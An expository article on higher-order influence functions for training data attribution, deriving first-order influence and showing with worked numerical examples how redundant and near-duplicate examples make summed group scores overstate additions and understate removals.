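# Higher-order influence functions and redundant training data

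## Influence functions and why their scores add up

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if its training data changed, without refitting it. In machine learning they are used for training data attribution, which means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The usual, first-order version gives each training example a score, and a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Higher-order influence functions add terms for interactions between examples. These terms matter most for redundant data, where several examples carry much the same information and the effect of one depends on whether the others are present.

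In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) ask what effect each training instance has on a model. The direct way to answer is to remove the example, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for each of $n$ examples takes $n$ further training runs, and doing it for every possible group is infeasible because there are $2^n$ of them. Even spot checks take a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, checking the attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

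### Weights, groups and the actual effect

Let the model have parameters $\theta$, a list of $p$ numbers, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be its loss on example $i$. Give every example a weight $w_i$, and suppose that training finds the parameters with the smallest weighted total loss:

$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The last term penalizes large parameters, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes it. Examples in the training set start with weight 1, and candidates outside it start with weight 0. These starting weights are $w^0$, and plain $\hat\theta$ denotes the parameters they produce.

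Removing an example changes its weight by $-1$, and adding one changes it by $+1$, whether the example is new (0 to 1) or a second copy of one already in the dataset (1 to 2). For a group $S$, let $\delta$ be the list of weight changes, with $-1$ or $+1$ for the members of $S$ and 0 for every other example.

The target function $f(\theta)$ is the quantity whose change needs explaining, such as a prediction or the loss on a held-out example. The actual effect of the group is then

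$$\Delta_f(S) = f\big(\hat\theta(w^0+\delta)\big) - f(\hat\theta).$$

This follows the set-up of *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) and extends it to cover additions. Computing $\Delta_f(S)$ exactly requires retraining. All other methods try to approximate it with less computation.

### The first-order formula, step by step

The derivation needs two kinds of derivative. The gradient of a function, written $\nabla$, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as each parameter moves. It measures curvature: where the loss curves steeply, a small move of the parameters away from the minimum raises the loss a lot, and where the loss is nearly flat the same move costs little. Write $g_i = \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$ for the gradient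 of example $i$ at the fitted parameters, and

$$H = \sum_i w^0_i\,\nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta) + \lambda I$$

for the Hessian of the total loss there ($I$ is the identity matrix).

Start from the fact that the total loss has no slope at its minimum:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\ell_i\big(\hat\theta(w)\big) + \lambda\,\hat\theta(w) = 0 .$$

This holds at every nearby setting of the weights, because $\hat\theta(w)$ is by definition the minimum for those weights. So the left-hand side stays at zero as $w_j$ varies, and its derivative in $w_j$ is zero too. That derivative has two parts. The weight $w_j$ multiplies the gradient of example $j$ directly, and the fitted parameters also move, which shifts all the gradients at once:

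$$g_j + H\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_j} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_j} = -H^{-1} g_j .$$

Extra weight on example $j$ moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on $j$, while the other training points limit how far they move. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the Hessian factor as the "resistance" of those other points. If they barely constrain the model in the direction of $g_j$, the parameters move a long way.

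The chain rule carries the shift through to the target function:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_j .$$

This $\phi_j$ is the first-order influence of example $j$ per unit of weight. Adding the example changes $f$ by roughly $\phi_j$, and removing it changes $f$ by roughly $-\phi_j$. When $f$ is a held-out loss, a negative $\phi_j$ means the example is helpful, because giving it more weight would lower the loss.

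Published formulas differ from this one in sign and scale. Koh and Liang average the loss over the $n$ examples rather than summing it, so removing an example is a weight change of $-1/n$ and the score is $n\phi_j$. Koh and colleagues use the total loss but report the effect of removal, which is $-\phi_j$. Hammoudeh and Lowd call influence positive when an example improves the model, whatever the sign of the underlying derivative. These differences don't change the substance, but they do affect comparisons of numbers across papers.

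### Where the score becomes a sum

Now change the weights of a whole group. To first order, the effect is each weight change times the matching slope:

$$\Delta_f(S) \;\approx\; \sum_{j\in S} \delta_j\,\phi_j .$$

This step makes a group's score the sum of its members' scores, a property called additivity. Koh and colleagues picture fading the group out gradually as $t$ goes from 0 (all present) to 1 (all gone). First-order influence takes the slope of $f$ at $t=0$ and extends it as a straight line to $t=1$. The slope for fading out several examples together is the sum of the slopes for fading out each one, so the changes predicted by the straight lines add up too.

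Every term uses the same $H$ and $\nabla f$, both evaluated on the original model with all its original data. Even when examples $j$ and $k$ are both removed, the score for $k$ is computed as if $j$ were still present. No term represents removing both, so their interaction (the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects) is zero by construction.

The effects of retraining don't add up this way. One example is a model that fits a single number $\theta$ to the values 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 by minimising the sum of half the squared distances. The fitted value is their mean, 4. The Hessian is 5, because each value contributes 1. For $f(\theta)=\theta$, the influence of a value $x$ is therefore $(x-4)/5$.

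| Removed | Actual change in the mean | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 6 and 8 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The estimates add up exactly, but the actual changes from removing the 8 and the 6 separately, −1.0 and −0.5, sum to −1.5, while removing both changes the mean by −2.0. Removing the 6 has a larger effect once the 8 is gone, because the mean is then 3, further from the 6 than before, and the 6 is one value in four instead of one in five. With near-duplicates, the direction of the error depends on whether one is adding or removing examples. Additivity is a property of the approximation, so a group score that equals the sum of its parts is no evidence that the examples act independently.

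Koh and colleagues point out one case in which even the first-order score is not additive. If $f$ is the loss on the removed examples themselves, the target function changes with the group, and the estimate becomes $\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} g_i^\top H^{-1} g_j$, which contains cross terms. These terms come from the change in $f$; the estimated shift in the parameters is still a sum over the removed examples.

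Additivity also makes the method fast. Building and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, which is infeasible for a large network. Koh and Liang instead approximate the single vector $H^{-1}\nabla f$ using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. A dot product with each $g_j$ then gives all $n$ scores, and scoring any of the $2^n$ groups only requires adding its members' scores.

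### What the derivation assumes

The losses must be twice differentiable, and $f$ must be differentiable. Training must have reached a minimum; otherwise the zero-slope equation does not hold. $H$ must also be invertible. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the data don't determine where the parameters sit along it, and $H^{-1}$ does not exist. The standard condition is that $H$ is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty $\lambda > 0$ satisfies all of these conditions.

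Neural networks usually don't meet this condition (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). The common repair is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). This approximation treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and so never has negative curvature. Adding a small multiple of the identity, known as damping, then makes the matrix invertible.

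Even when every assumption holds, the formula is exact only in the limit of tiny weight changes. Whether a change of $-1$ in an example's weight counts as tiny depends on how much the fit relies on that example.

### Leverage

For linear regression there is an exact measure of that reliance. Let example $i$ have features $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$, let the loss be half the squared error, and set $\lambda=0$. Then $H = X^\top X$, where $X$ stacks the feature vectors as rows. The leverage of example $i$ is

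$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i ,$$

a number between 0 and 1. If $y_i$ went up by one unit and the model were fitted again, the prediction at $x_i$ would go up by $h_i$. Leverage near 0 means that the other data settle the prediction there, and leverage near 1 means that the example all but dictates it.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, used this quantity, without yet calling it leverage, to write down what deleting one observation does to the fit. With $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta$ for the residual, the exact shift is

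$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = -\,\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i} .$$

The first-order formula gives the same expression without the denominator. So for a single deletion in linear regression, the first-order estimate has exactly the right direction but only $1-h_i$ times the true size. The estimate is 1% too small at a leverage of 0.01 and 50% too small at 0.5. In the five-number example, every value has leverage 1/5, which is why the table shows −0.8 instead of the true −1.0. The leverages in a regression sum to the number of parameters, so when there are many more examples than parameters, most leverages are small and first-order scores for single examples are usually good.

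Cook wanted to find the observations that most affect the fit. In US employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the largest residual relative to its standard error was for 1956, but deleting 1951 changed the fit most. Neither the residuals nor the leverages alone would have identified 1951.

### From the jackknife to language models

The derivation is older than Cook's paper. The jackknife, a standard way of estimating the variance of a statistic, leaves out one observation at a time and recomputes. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, proposes giving the observation "only slightly less weight than the others" and taking the limit as the difference goes to zero. One of its examples is an estimate defined as the value at which a weighted sum equals zero. Differentiating that equation with respect to a weight gives the formula above in one dimension, a gradient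 divided by a curvature. Jaeckel also carried the expansion to second order to estimate bias.

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative to measure how sensitive the estimator is to small contaminations of the data. The name "influence function" comes from this line of work. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) applied a linear approximation in the weights to cross-validation and the bootstrap, which otherwise need a new fit for each reweighting of the data.

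Koh and Liang brought the idea to modern machine learning by using the loss on a test example as the target. They tested it on a logistic regression classifier of handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, removed each in turn and retrained. Predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. This is good evidence that the method works for single removals from a large dataset with a convex loss, where it should work in theory.

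Applying influence functions to language models stretches the approximation much further. The *DATE-LM* benchmark (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing factual statements to their sources. No method was best at all three. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of approximating the Hessian, from ignoring curvature to K-FAC, which builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carried a given grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether the high-scoring examples were those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

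They also rescaled every gradient to unit length so that a few very large ones wouldn't dominate the rankings. This is sensible for retrieval, but it gives each example its own scale factor, so the sum of these scores no longer estimates a group effect, even to first order.

People nonetheless often want to know about groups. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, scored pretraining documents for the language model OLMo3-7B, found the scores of individual documents too noisy to use, and therefore pooled them into 576 bins by topic and format. In a partial check, making the model unlearn high-scoring topics hurt performance on the matching benchmark more than random baselines did. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

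Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) explicitly state the assumption behind pooling scores in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library from the research group EleutherAI. The library's methods approximate the effect of leaving out one example, and they assume that removing a set has roughly the summed effect of removing its members one by one. This assumption applies both to the library's influence functions and to its more compute-intensive methods, which differentiate through the training run itself. A better Hessian or a more accurate derivative improves the individual scores but does not account for interactions between examples.

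## What redundancy means when examples are added and when they are removed

Summed first-order scores omit all interactions between examples, and near-duplicates interact strongly. The resulting error is usually explained as double counting. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give the example of two near-duplicates that both get high scores. Once the first is in the training set, the second contributes very little, but a sum of scores counts their shared information twice, so the estimate for the pair is too large.

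Summing individual influences double-counts redundant examples when one adds data, but the sum is too small when one removes data. Heo and colleagues also make this point, and Koh and colleagues, whose experiments all removed data, remark in their discussion that "underestimation turns into overestimation" when one adds points. Hammoudeh and Lowd report only that the influence of a related group is generally at least the sum of its members' influences. Their finding describes removal, so it is consistent with double-counting when data are added.

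### Interaction as a second difference

Take two examples $j$ and $k$ and a base dataset that contains neither. Write $f_0$ for the value of the target function after training on the base alone, $f_j$ and $f_k$ for its value after training on the base plus one of the two, and $f_{jk}$ for its value after training on the base plus both. The interaction is

$$I_{jk} = f_{jk} - f_j - f_k + f_0 .$$

The quantity $I_{jk}$ is a second difference. It equals the effect of adding $k$ when $j$ is present, $f_{jk}-f_j$, minus the effect of adding $k$ when $j$ is absent, $f_k-f_0$.

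Adding both examples to the base changes $f$ by $f_{jk}-f_0$. The two separate additions sum to $(f_j-f_0)+(f_k-f_0)$, so the joint effect exceeds the sum by exactly $I_{jk}$. Removing both examples from the full dataset changes $f$ by $f_0-f_{jk}$. The two separate removals sum to $(f_k-f_{jk})+(f_j-f_{jk})$, so the joint effect again exceeds the sum by $I_{jk}$.

So the interaction has the same value and sign whether the examples are added or removed, but their separate effects change sign. If adding either example raises $f$ and $I_{jk}$ is negative, adding both raises $f$ by less than the sum of adding each alone. This is redundancy. When the examples are removed, each single removal lowers $f$ and the negative interaction lowers it further, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of the single removals. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call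 this amplification. A pair that is redundant when added therefore shows amplification when removed, as long as removing either example alone still moves $f$ in the opposite direction from adding it.

### Two copies in, two copies out

A model with one parameter shows all of this in numbers. It predicts $\theta x$ from an input $x$, the loss is half the squared error, and there is no penalty. The dataset has four examples with input 1 and label 0, plus $m$ identical examples with input 1 and label 1. The fitted parameter is the mean label,

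$$\hat\theta = \frac{m}{m+4},$$

and the target function is $f(\theta)=\theta$. Each example contributes 1 to the Hessian, so $H=m+4$. The gradient of a label-1 example is $\hat\theta-1$, which equals $-4/(m+4)$. Its first-order influence is therefore

$$\phi = \frac{1-\hat\theta}{H} = \frac{4}{(m+4)^2}.$$

Start with no copies ($m=0$), add two, and then take the same two out.

| Change | Actual joint effect | Sum of the actual single effects | First-order estimate |
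|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two copies to the four | +0.333 | +0.400 | +0.500 |
| Removing both copies again | −0.333 | −0.267 | −0.222 |

The first row uses $\phi = 4/16 = 0.25$ per copy, and the second uses $\phi = 4/36 = 0.111$. The true effect has the same size in both rows because the second change undoes the first. The first-order sum is 50% too large when the copies are added and a third too small when they are removed.

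The middle column shows how much of this error comes from the interaction. Adding one copy moves the parameter to 1/5, so two separate additions sum to 0.400, and the joint effect is 0.067 smaller. Removing one of the two copies moves the parameter from 1/3 to 1/5, so the leave-one-out effects sum to 0.267 in size, and the joint effect is 0.067 larger. When people record effects as sizes, as they often do, the interaction appears as −0.067 for addition and +0.067 for removal. With signs kept, it is −0.067 in both rows.

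The rest of the error comes from the individual scores, which are inaccurate even for a single example. They account for 0.100 of the total error of 0.167 when examples are added, and for 0.044 of 0.111 when they are removed. Perfect leave-one-out scores would eliminate this part of the error but leave the other 0.067 in both cases.

A graph also shows why the direction of the error flips. The curve $m/(m+4)$ flattens as $m$ increases, so a tangent to it lies above the curve everywhere except the point where they touch. First-order influence uses the tangent at the starting point to predict the change. As $m$ increases from 0, the tangent rises faster than the curve, so the predicted rise is too large. As $m$ decreases from 2, the tangent falls more slowly than the curve, so the predicted fall is too small.

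The curvature in this example comes from the parameter, and a target function that is itself curved can reverse the rule. Suppose $f$ is the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on a test example with input 1 and label 0, so the label-1 copies increase the loss. Removing both copies lowers the loss by 0.056, less than the first-order estimate of 0.074. If the test label is 1, removing them raises the loss by 0.278, more than the estimate of 0.148. Koh and colleagues saw this pattern in logistic regression on real data, where the summed estimates tended to underestimate the effect of removing a group, except on test loss when the removal lowered it. The rule that first-order estimates are too large when adding examples and too small when removing them is therefore safest for copies and for targets such as a linear model's prediction.

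### What the inverse Hessian already discounts

First-order influence does reflect redundancy, because every score comes from a model trained with all the other copies present, and those copies lower the score. The table follows one label-1 example as the number of copies grows. Its last column gives gradient similarity, a simpler score that doesn't use the Hessian.

| Copies $m$ | Actual fall in $\hat\theta$ on removing all copies | First-order score of one copy | Sum of first-order scores | Gradient similarity of one copy |
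|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.800 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The score of one copy falls because the model fits label 1 better, which shrinks the gradient, and because more examples constrain the parameter, which increases the Hessian. Together, these effects cut the score by a factor of 16 between the first row and the last. Sixteen copies therefore have the same total score as one copy on its own, 0.16, even though removing all sixteen lowers the parameter by 0.80. Each copy after the fourth reduces the group's total score while increasing its actual effect.

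An exact formula for regression with one parameter explains where the discount goes wrong. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show that removing a set $S$ lowers the fitted slope by

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual under the original fit. The numerator is the pull that the removed examples exerted, and the denominator is the curvature that remains without them. For the sixteen copies the pull is $16\times 0.2 = 3.2$ and the four remaining examples have curvature 4, which gives 0.80. First-order influence has the same numerator but divides it by the full curvature, 20, because the Hessian still includes the sixteen examples that are about to leave. In other words, the discount is right for a small change to the full dataset, and it becomes too strong as the copies disappear.

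Gradient similarity scores a training example by the inner product of its gradient with the target's gradient. It doesn't divide by the curvature, which amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. GradSim, the version that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, follows *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TracIn. TracIn tracks the loss on a test point during training, and in its idealised form the scores of all training examples sum to the total reduction in that loss. Copies of an example therefore share credit for what happened in that run, but the sum can't be used to tell what another run without them would have produced.

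The missing discount shows up when one compares examples from crowded and sparse parts of the data. Suppose one parameter is fitted to 20 examples with input 1 and a second parameter to 5 others, with no example involving both. Take one example from each side, each with a residual of 0.5. By first-order influence, the example from the crowded side moves its own prediction by $0.5/20 = 0.025$ and the example from the sparse side by $0.5/5=0.1$. Gradient similarity gives both 0.5. In the table above the similarity score does fall with $m$, but only because the copies become easier to fit. (Its sum there is exactly four times the actual effect in every row. This is an accident of the example, in which the same four examples remain however many copies leave.)

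Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the two scores estimate different effects. Gradient similarity approximates the effect of one extra training step on an example, while influence functions approximate the effect once the model reaches a new optimum. The two rankings of training examples were nearly uncorrelated on a penalized logistic regression classifier of clothing images, a model simple enough for both quantities to be computed accurately. They also computed the exact effects of leaving an example out and of giving it extra weight, and got different rankings. That fits the flip in sign above, since even exact calculations for addition and removal start from different points on the same curve.

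### Formulas for any number of copies

For squared loss there is an exact formula for changing the number of copies. Let $\delta$ be the total change in weight on one example with features $x$, so that $\delta=+c$ adds $c$ copies and $\delta=-c$ removes them. The change in the dataset turns the Hessian into $H+\delta xx^\top$. Because the loss is quadratic, dividing the gradient by this new Hessian gives the retrained parameters exactly. A standard identity for inverting a matrix after such a change (the Sherman–Morrison formula) then gives, for any target that is linear in the parameters,

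$$\Delta_f = \frac{\delta\,\phi}{1+\delta\, q}, \qquad q = x^\top H^{-1}x .$$

The numerator is the first-order estimate. The denominator is larger than 1 when copies are added and smaller than 1 when they are removed, so the first-order estimate overstates the effect of adding copies and understates the effect of removing them. For two copies added, $q=1/4$ and the result is $0.5/1.5=0.333$. For two removed, $q=1/6$ and the result is $-0.222/0.667=-0.333$. When $\delta q$ is small, the leading correction to the first-order estimate is $-\delta^2 q\phi$. Because $\delta$ is squared, this term keeps its sign when $\delta$ changes sign, so a second-order term can correct both errors.

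On removal, $q$ is the leverage $h$ of a single copy, and $ch$ is the leverage of the whole set of copies. The first-order sum is then too small by a factor of $1/(1-ch)$. Hu and colleagues compare the group with one of its members instead, and prove that in linear regression

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch},$$

which is greater than $c$ whenever there are at least two copies and $h$ is positive. In the running example the ratio is 2.5 for two copies. For sixteen copies $h$ is only 0.05, which would normally count as a low leverage, yet removing all sixteen has 76 times the effect of removing one. The ratio has no upper limit. As $ch$ approaches 1, the copies become nearly the only data that determine the prediction at that input, and each of them can still look dispensable as long as the others stay.

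Koh and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of two-class models, including logistic regression, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the parameters. Retraining has no exact formula there, so the result concerns the Newton step, an estimate of the retrained parameters that uses the Hessian of the changed dataset. For $c$ copies of one example and a linear prediction as the target, they find

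$$\text{Newton estimate} = \frac{\text{first-order estimate}}{1 - c\,a\,x^\top H^{-1}x},$$

where $a$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. For squared loss $a=1$, and the formula agrees with the exact one. For logistic regression $a = p(1-p)$, with $p$ the predicted probability, so copies that the model classifies with great confidence contribute little curvature. The penalty also keeps the amplification finite. The Newton estimate lies between the first-order estimate and $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$ times it, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the unpenalized Hessian, that is, its curvature in the steepest direction. With a weak penalty this range is wide.

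The factor by which a group's score is too small depends on how much other data supports the same direction. If the factor were the same for every group, the ranking of groups would not change, but a wide range of factors can change it. Koh and colleagues used this to build a dataset of four distinct points, each repeated many times, with two points of opposite classes on each axis of a plane. They adjusted the points' distances from the origin so that the factor grew quickly for copies on one axis and slowly for copies on the other. A group with a low first-order score could then have a large effect, even though every group consisted of copies of a single point.

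### Near-duplicates, cancellation and complementary pairs

Real datasets contain many near-duplicates that are not exact copies. Hu and colleagues say only that their result for copies should extend "intuitively" to clusters of similar examples, but their formula for removing a pair makes the extension fairly concrete. It uses the cross-leverage $h_{ij}=x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j$, which says how far a one-unit change in the label of $j$ would move the prediction at $i$. Write $\Delta_i$ for the actual effect of removing $i$ alone, $r_i$ for its residual and $x_t$ for the test input. The actual effect of removing both is

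$$\Delta_{ij}=\frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(\Delta_i+\Delta_j)\;-\;h_{ij}\,x_t^\top H^{-1}(x_i r_j+x_j r_i)}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

If the cross-leverage is zero, this reduces to $\Delta_i+\Delta_j$, the sum of the exact single effects. For a balanced pair, with equal leverage $h$, equal residuals and the same first-order influence on the test prediction, the joint effect is $2(1-h)/(1-h-h_{ij})$ times a single effect. With $h=0.3$, this ratio is 2 for unrelated examples, about 2.5 when the cross-leverage is 0.15, and 3.5 for exact copies, which have a cross-leverage of 0.3. Near-duplicates therefore behave like a weaker version of exact copies, to a degree that depends on their cross-leverage.

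Redundancy depends on how similar examples are in the features that the model uses. Two sentences could be near-duplicates in those features despite different wording, or differ in an important feature despite being almost identical. Bai and Zhi (2026) prove a related result in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* They use a measure of how well a selected set of examples covers the feature space, and show that if the features of all examples are orthogonal, the value of one example doesn't depend on which others are in the set. By this measure, an exact duplicate of an example already in the set adds nothing, while a near-duplicate adds whatever part of its features points in a new direction.

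The pair formula also allows the opposite of amplification, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation. Removing a second example can undo part of the effect of removing the first, even when each removal alone moves the target in the same direction. For example, suppose we fit a line with an intercept to the points $(-2,-1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,4)$. The target is the prediction at $x=0$, which is 0.6 before any removal.

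| Removed | Prediction at $x=0$ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First point | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Last point | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Both | 0.0 | −0.6 |

With every point present, the last one tilts the line so steeply that the first point lies above it, and removing the first point lowers the prediction. Without the last point, the line is flatter and the first point lies below it, so removing the first point raises the prediction. The two points are at opposite ends of the line and have a negative cross-leverage ($-0.2$), so they are far from duplicates.

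The combined effect of a complementary pair of examples is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Heo and colleagues find that, when the target is a loss, complementary pairs tend to be similar inputs with different labels, while similar inputs with the same label tend to be redundant. For example, suppose a regression has two features, a penalty of $\lambda=1$ and no data, so both weights start at zero. Example $a$ has features $(1,1)$ and label 1, and example $b$ has features $(1,0)$ and label 0. The target is the weight on the second feature, the only one on which the two inputs differ. Adding $a$ alone raises this weight to 0.333, because the two features contribute equally to the prediction. Adding $b$ alone leaves it at zero. Adding both raises it to 0.400, because fitting $b$ lowers the weight on the shared feature, so the second feature has to account for more of $a$'s label.

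The interaction here is +0.067, and its effects are the opposite of redundancy's. Starting with both examples, the single removals change the weight by −0.400 and −0.067. These sum to −0.467, a larger change than the −0.400 from removing both. So a sum of exact leave-one-out effects can also overcount on removal when the examples depend on each other to be useful.

### Why low influence does not mean low importance

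The amplification formulas come from linear and logistic regression. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of near-duplicates in a language model and measured influence by retraining. They further trained GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on questions with short answers. The data had 1,000 unique records and another 100 records in five variants each (the true answer and four versions with one random token replaced). They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of these 1,500 records. A record's self-influence is its average loss across the models that did not train on it, minus its average loss across those that did.

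| Measure (mean) | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.105 | 1.292 |

BLEU here measures how closely the answer the model generates for a question matches the answer in the training data. Records with near-duplicates have about a third of the self-influence of unique records, which makes them look less memorized, but their BLEU scores are about five times as high. The scores varied a lot from record to record (the standard deviation was 0.313).

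The sampling explains most of the contradiction. Each variant had a 50% chance of entering each training set, independently of the others, so a model that left out one variant still trained on at least one of the other four in 15 cases out of 16. The "with" and "without" comparison therefore compared training on several near-copies with training on one fewer. The low self-influence correctly measures the effect of removing that one copy. Because it comes from actual retraining, a better approximation of leave-one-out effects would reproduce it.

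The ratio in the last row of the table can be used to spot such cases. A unique record has by far the largest influence on its own loss, while for a record with near-duplicates, several others come close. Meeus and colleagues applied this ratio to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, without planting duplicates. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another training image had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two images were visibly near-duplicates. The method takes a lot of compute, as it required training another 1,000 models.

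Bai and Zhi study an extreme case of this in a simplified model. Their data falls into groups of interchangeable examples, and the model learns everything it can from a group after seeing one member. If every group has at least two members, removing any single example changes nothing, so every example has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, even though removing a whole group still harms the model. Because the scores are all tied, they don't help in choosing data either. With ten equal groups in a large pool and room for ten examples, choosing by these scores amounts to a random draw, which covers about 6.5 groups on average, while a rule that re-evaluates the candidates after each choice covers all ten. In real data, a second example from a group usually teaches the model something, but in their experiments the fixed scores they tested still covered only 6.0 and 6.7 of ten groups, compared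 with 9.7 for the adaptive rule.

This problem matters in practice if payments are based on the scores. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Both would receive leave-one-out scores close to zero, because the model can learn the same material from the other owner's data. In the one-parameter example, suppose two owners each hold eight of the sixteen copies. Withdrawing one owner's data lowers the parameter by 0.133, and withdrawing both owners' data lowers it by 0.800. Payments based on single withdrawals would therefore cover a third of what the two owners contribute together.

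Statisticians looking for outliers found this problem decades ago and call it masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, define it as one outlier hiding the effect of another, and trace the discussion back to work from 1980. Gray and Ling (1984) noticed that the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix (the cross-leverages above) carry information about interactions between pairs. Lawrance (1995) pointed out that masking can make Cook's distance, the standard measure of how much a single deletion changes a regression, misleading.

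*Influence Analysis with Panel Data* (2023) makes this idea measurable by comparing one unit's influence before and after another is deleted. If the remaining unit's influence grows, the deleted unit was masking it, and if it shrinks, the deleted unit was boosting it. In the example with two copies, removing one changes the parameter by 0.133 when the other is present and by 0.200 when the other has already been removed, so each copy masks the other.

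Points can mask each other without being exact copies. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example of a regression with five points, three of which are neighbours. Each of the three has less influence on its own than another point elsewhere on the plot, but removing all three together changes the slope more than removing any other set of three, and leaves the fitted line flat.

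## When summed scores are good enough, and what the usual tests miss

Summed first-order scores can rank groups correctly even when they misstate the size of every group's effect. The ranking is enough to decide which data source to inspect first, but paying data owners or predicting how well a model will work after a deletion also requires the sizes.

The usual measure of a ranking is the Spearman correlation, which replaces every number with its rank and then correlates the ranks. Because it ignores the sizes of the numbers, it is 1 whenever two lists have the same order, and it is near 0 when their orders are unrelated.

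Redundancy can make the ranking of groups wrong, because summed scores underestimate some groups' effects by a larger factor than others. Suppose a model with squared loss has two parameters, and no example involves both. Each parameter has four examples with label 0. The first also has two identical examples with label 1, and the second has sixteen. Every input is 1, and the target function is the sum of the two parameters.

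| Removed | Actual change | Sum of first-order scores |
|---|---|---|
| The two copies | −0.333 | −0.222 |
| The sixteen copies | −0.800 | −0.160 |

The scores rank the pair above the sixteen, although removing the sixteen has more than twice the effect.

### The 2019 experiments on logistic regression

Koh and colleagues tested summed scores on real data. They trained penalized logistic regression on five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, images of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups of training examples (fewer for the digits), each with 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group.

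They tried to choose groups that would make the approximation fail. Some groups contained examples that shared a feature value, and others were clusters of examples with similar inputs or similar gradients. They also drew random groups for comparison. The remaining 1,200 groups consisted of examples with large positive or large negative influence on one of six test points.

The Spearman correlation between summed scores and retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every case, even though the summed scores were often far off in size and mostly too small. Stronger penalties generally raised the correlation.

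The design probably made the groups easier to rank. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and most groups came from the extremes of the influence ranking, so the true effects covered a wide range. The result is good evidence that summed scores can tell large effects from small ones, but weaker evidence that they can order two groups of the same size with similar effects.

Groups that arose naturally gave more mixed results. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, 380 crowdworkers wrote the 392,702 training examples. The correlation between a worker's summed score and the effect of removing that worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text, which is lower than for the constructed groups but still useful. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence. When Koh and colleagues removed the 35,000 examples of the most prolific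 worker, performance moved in the predicted direction. The model was weak, with 50.4% accuracy on a three-way choice. In the chemical and disease data, the groups were the examples labelled by each of 28 hand-written rules, and the ranking by summed score was essentially perfect.

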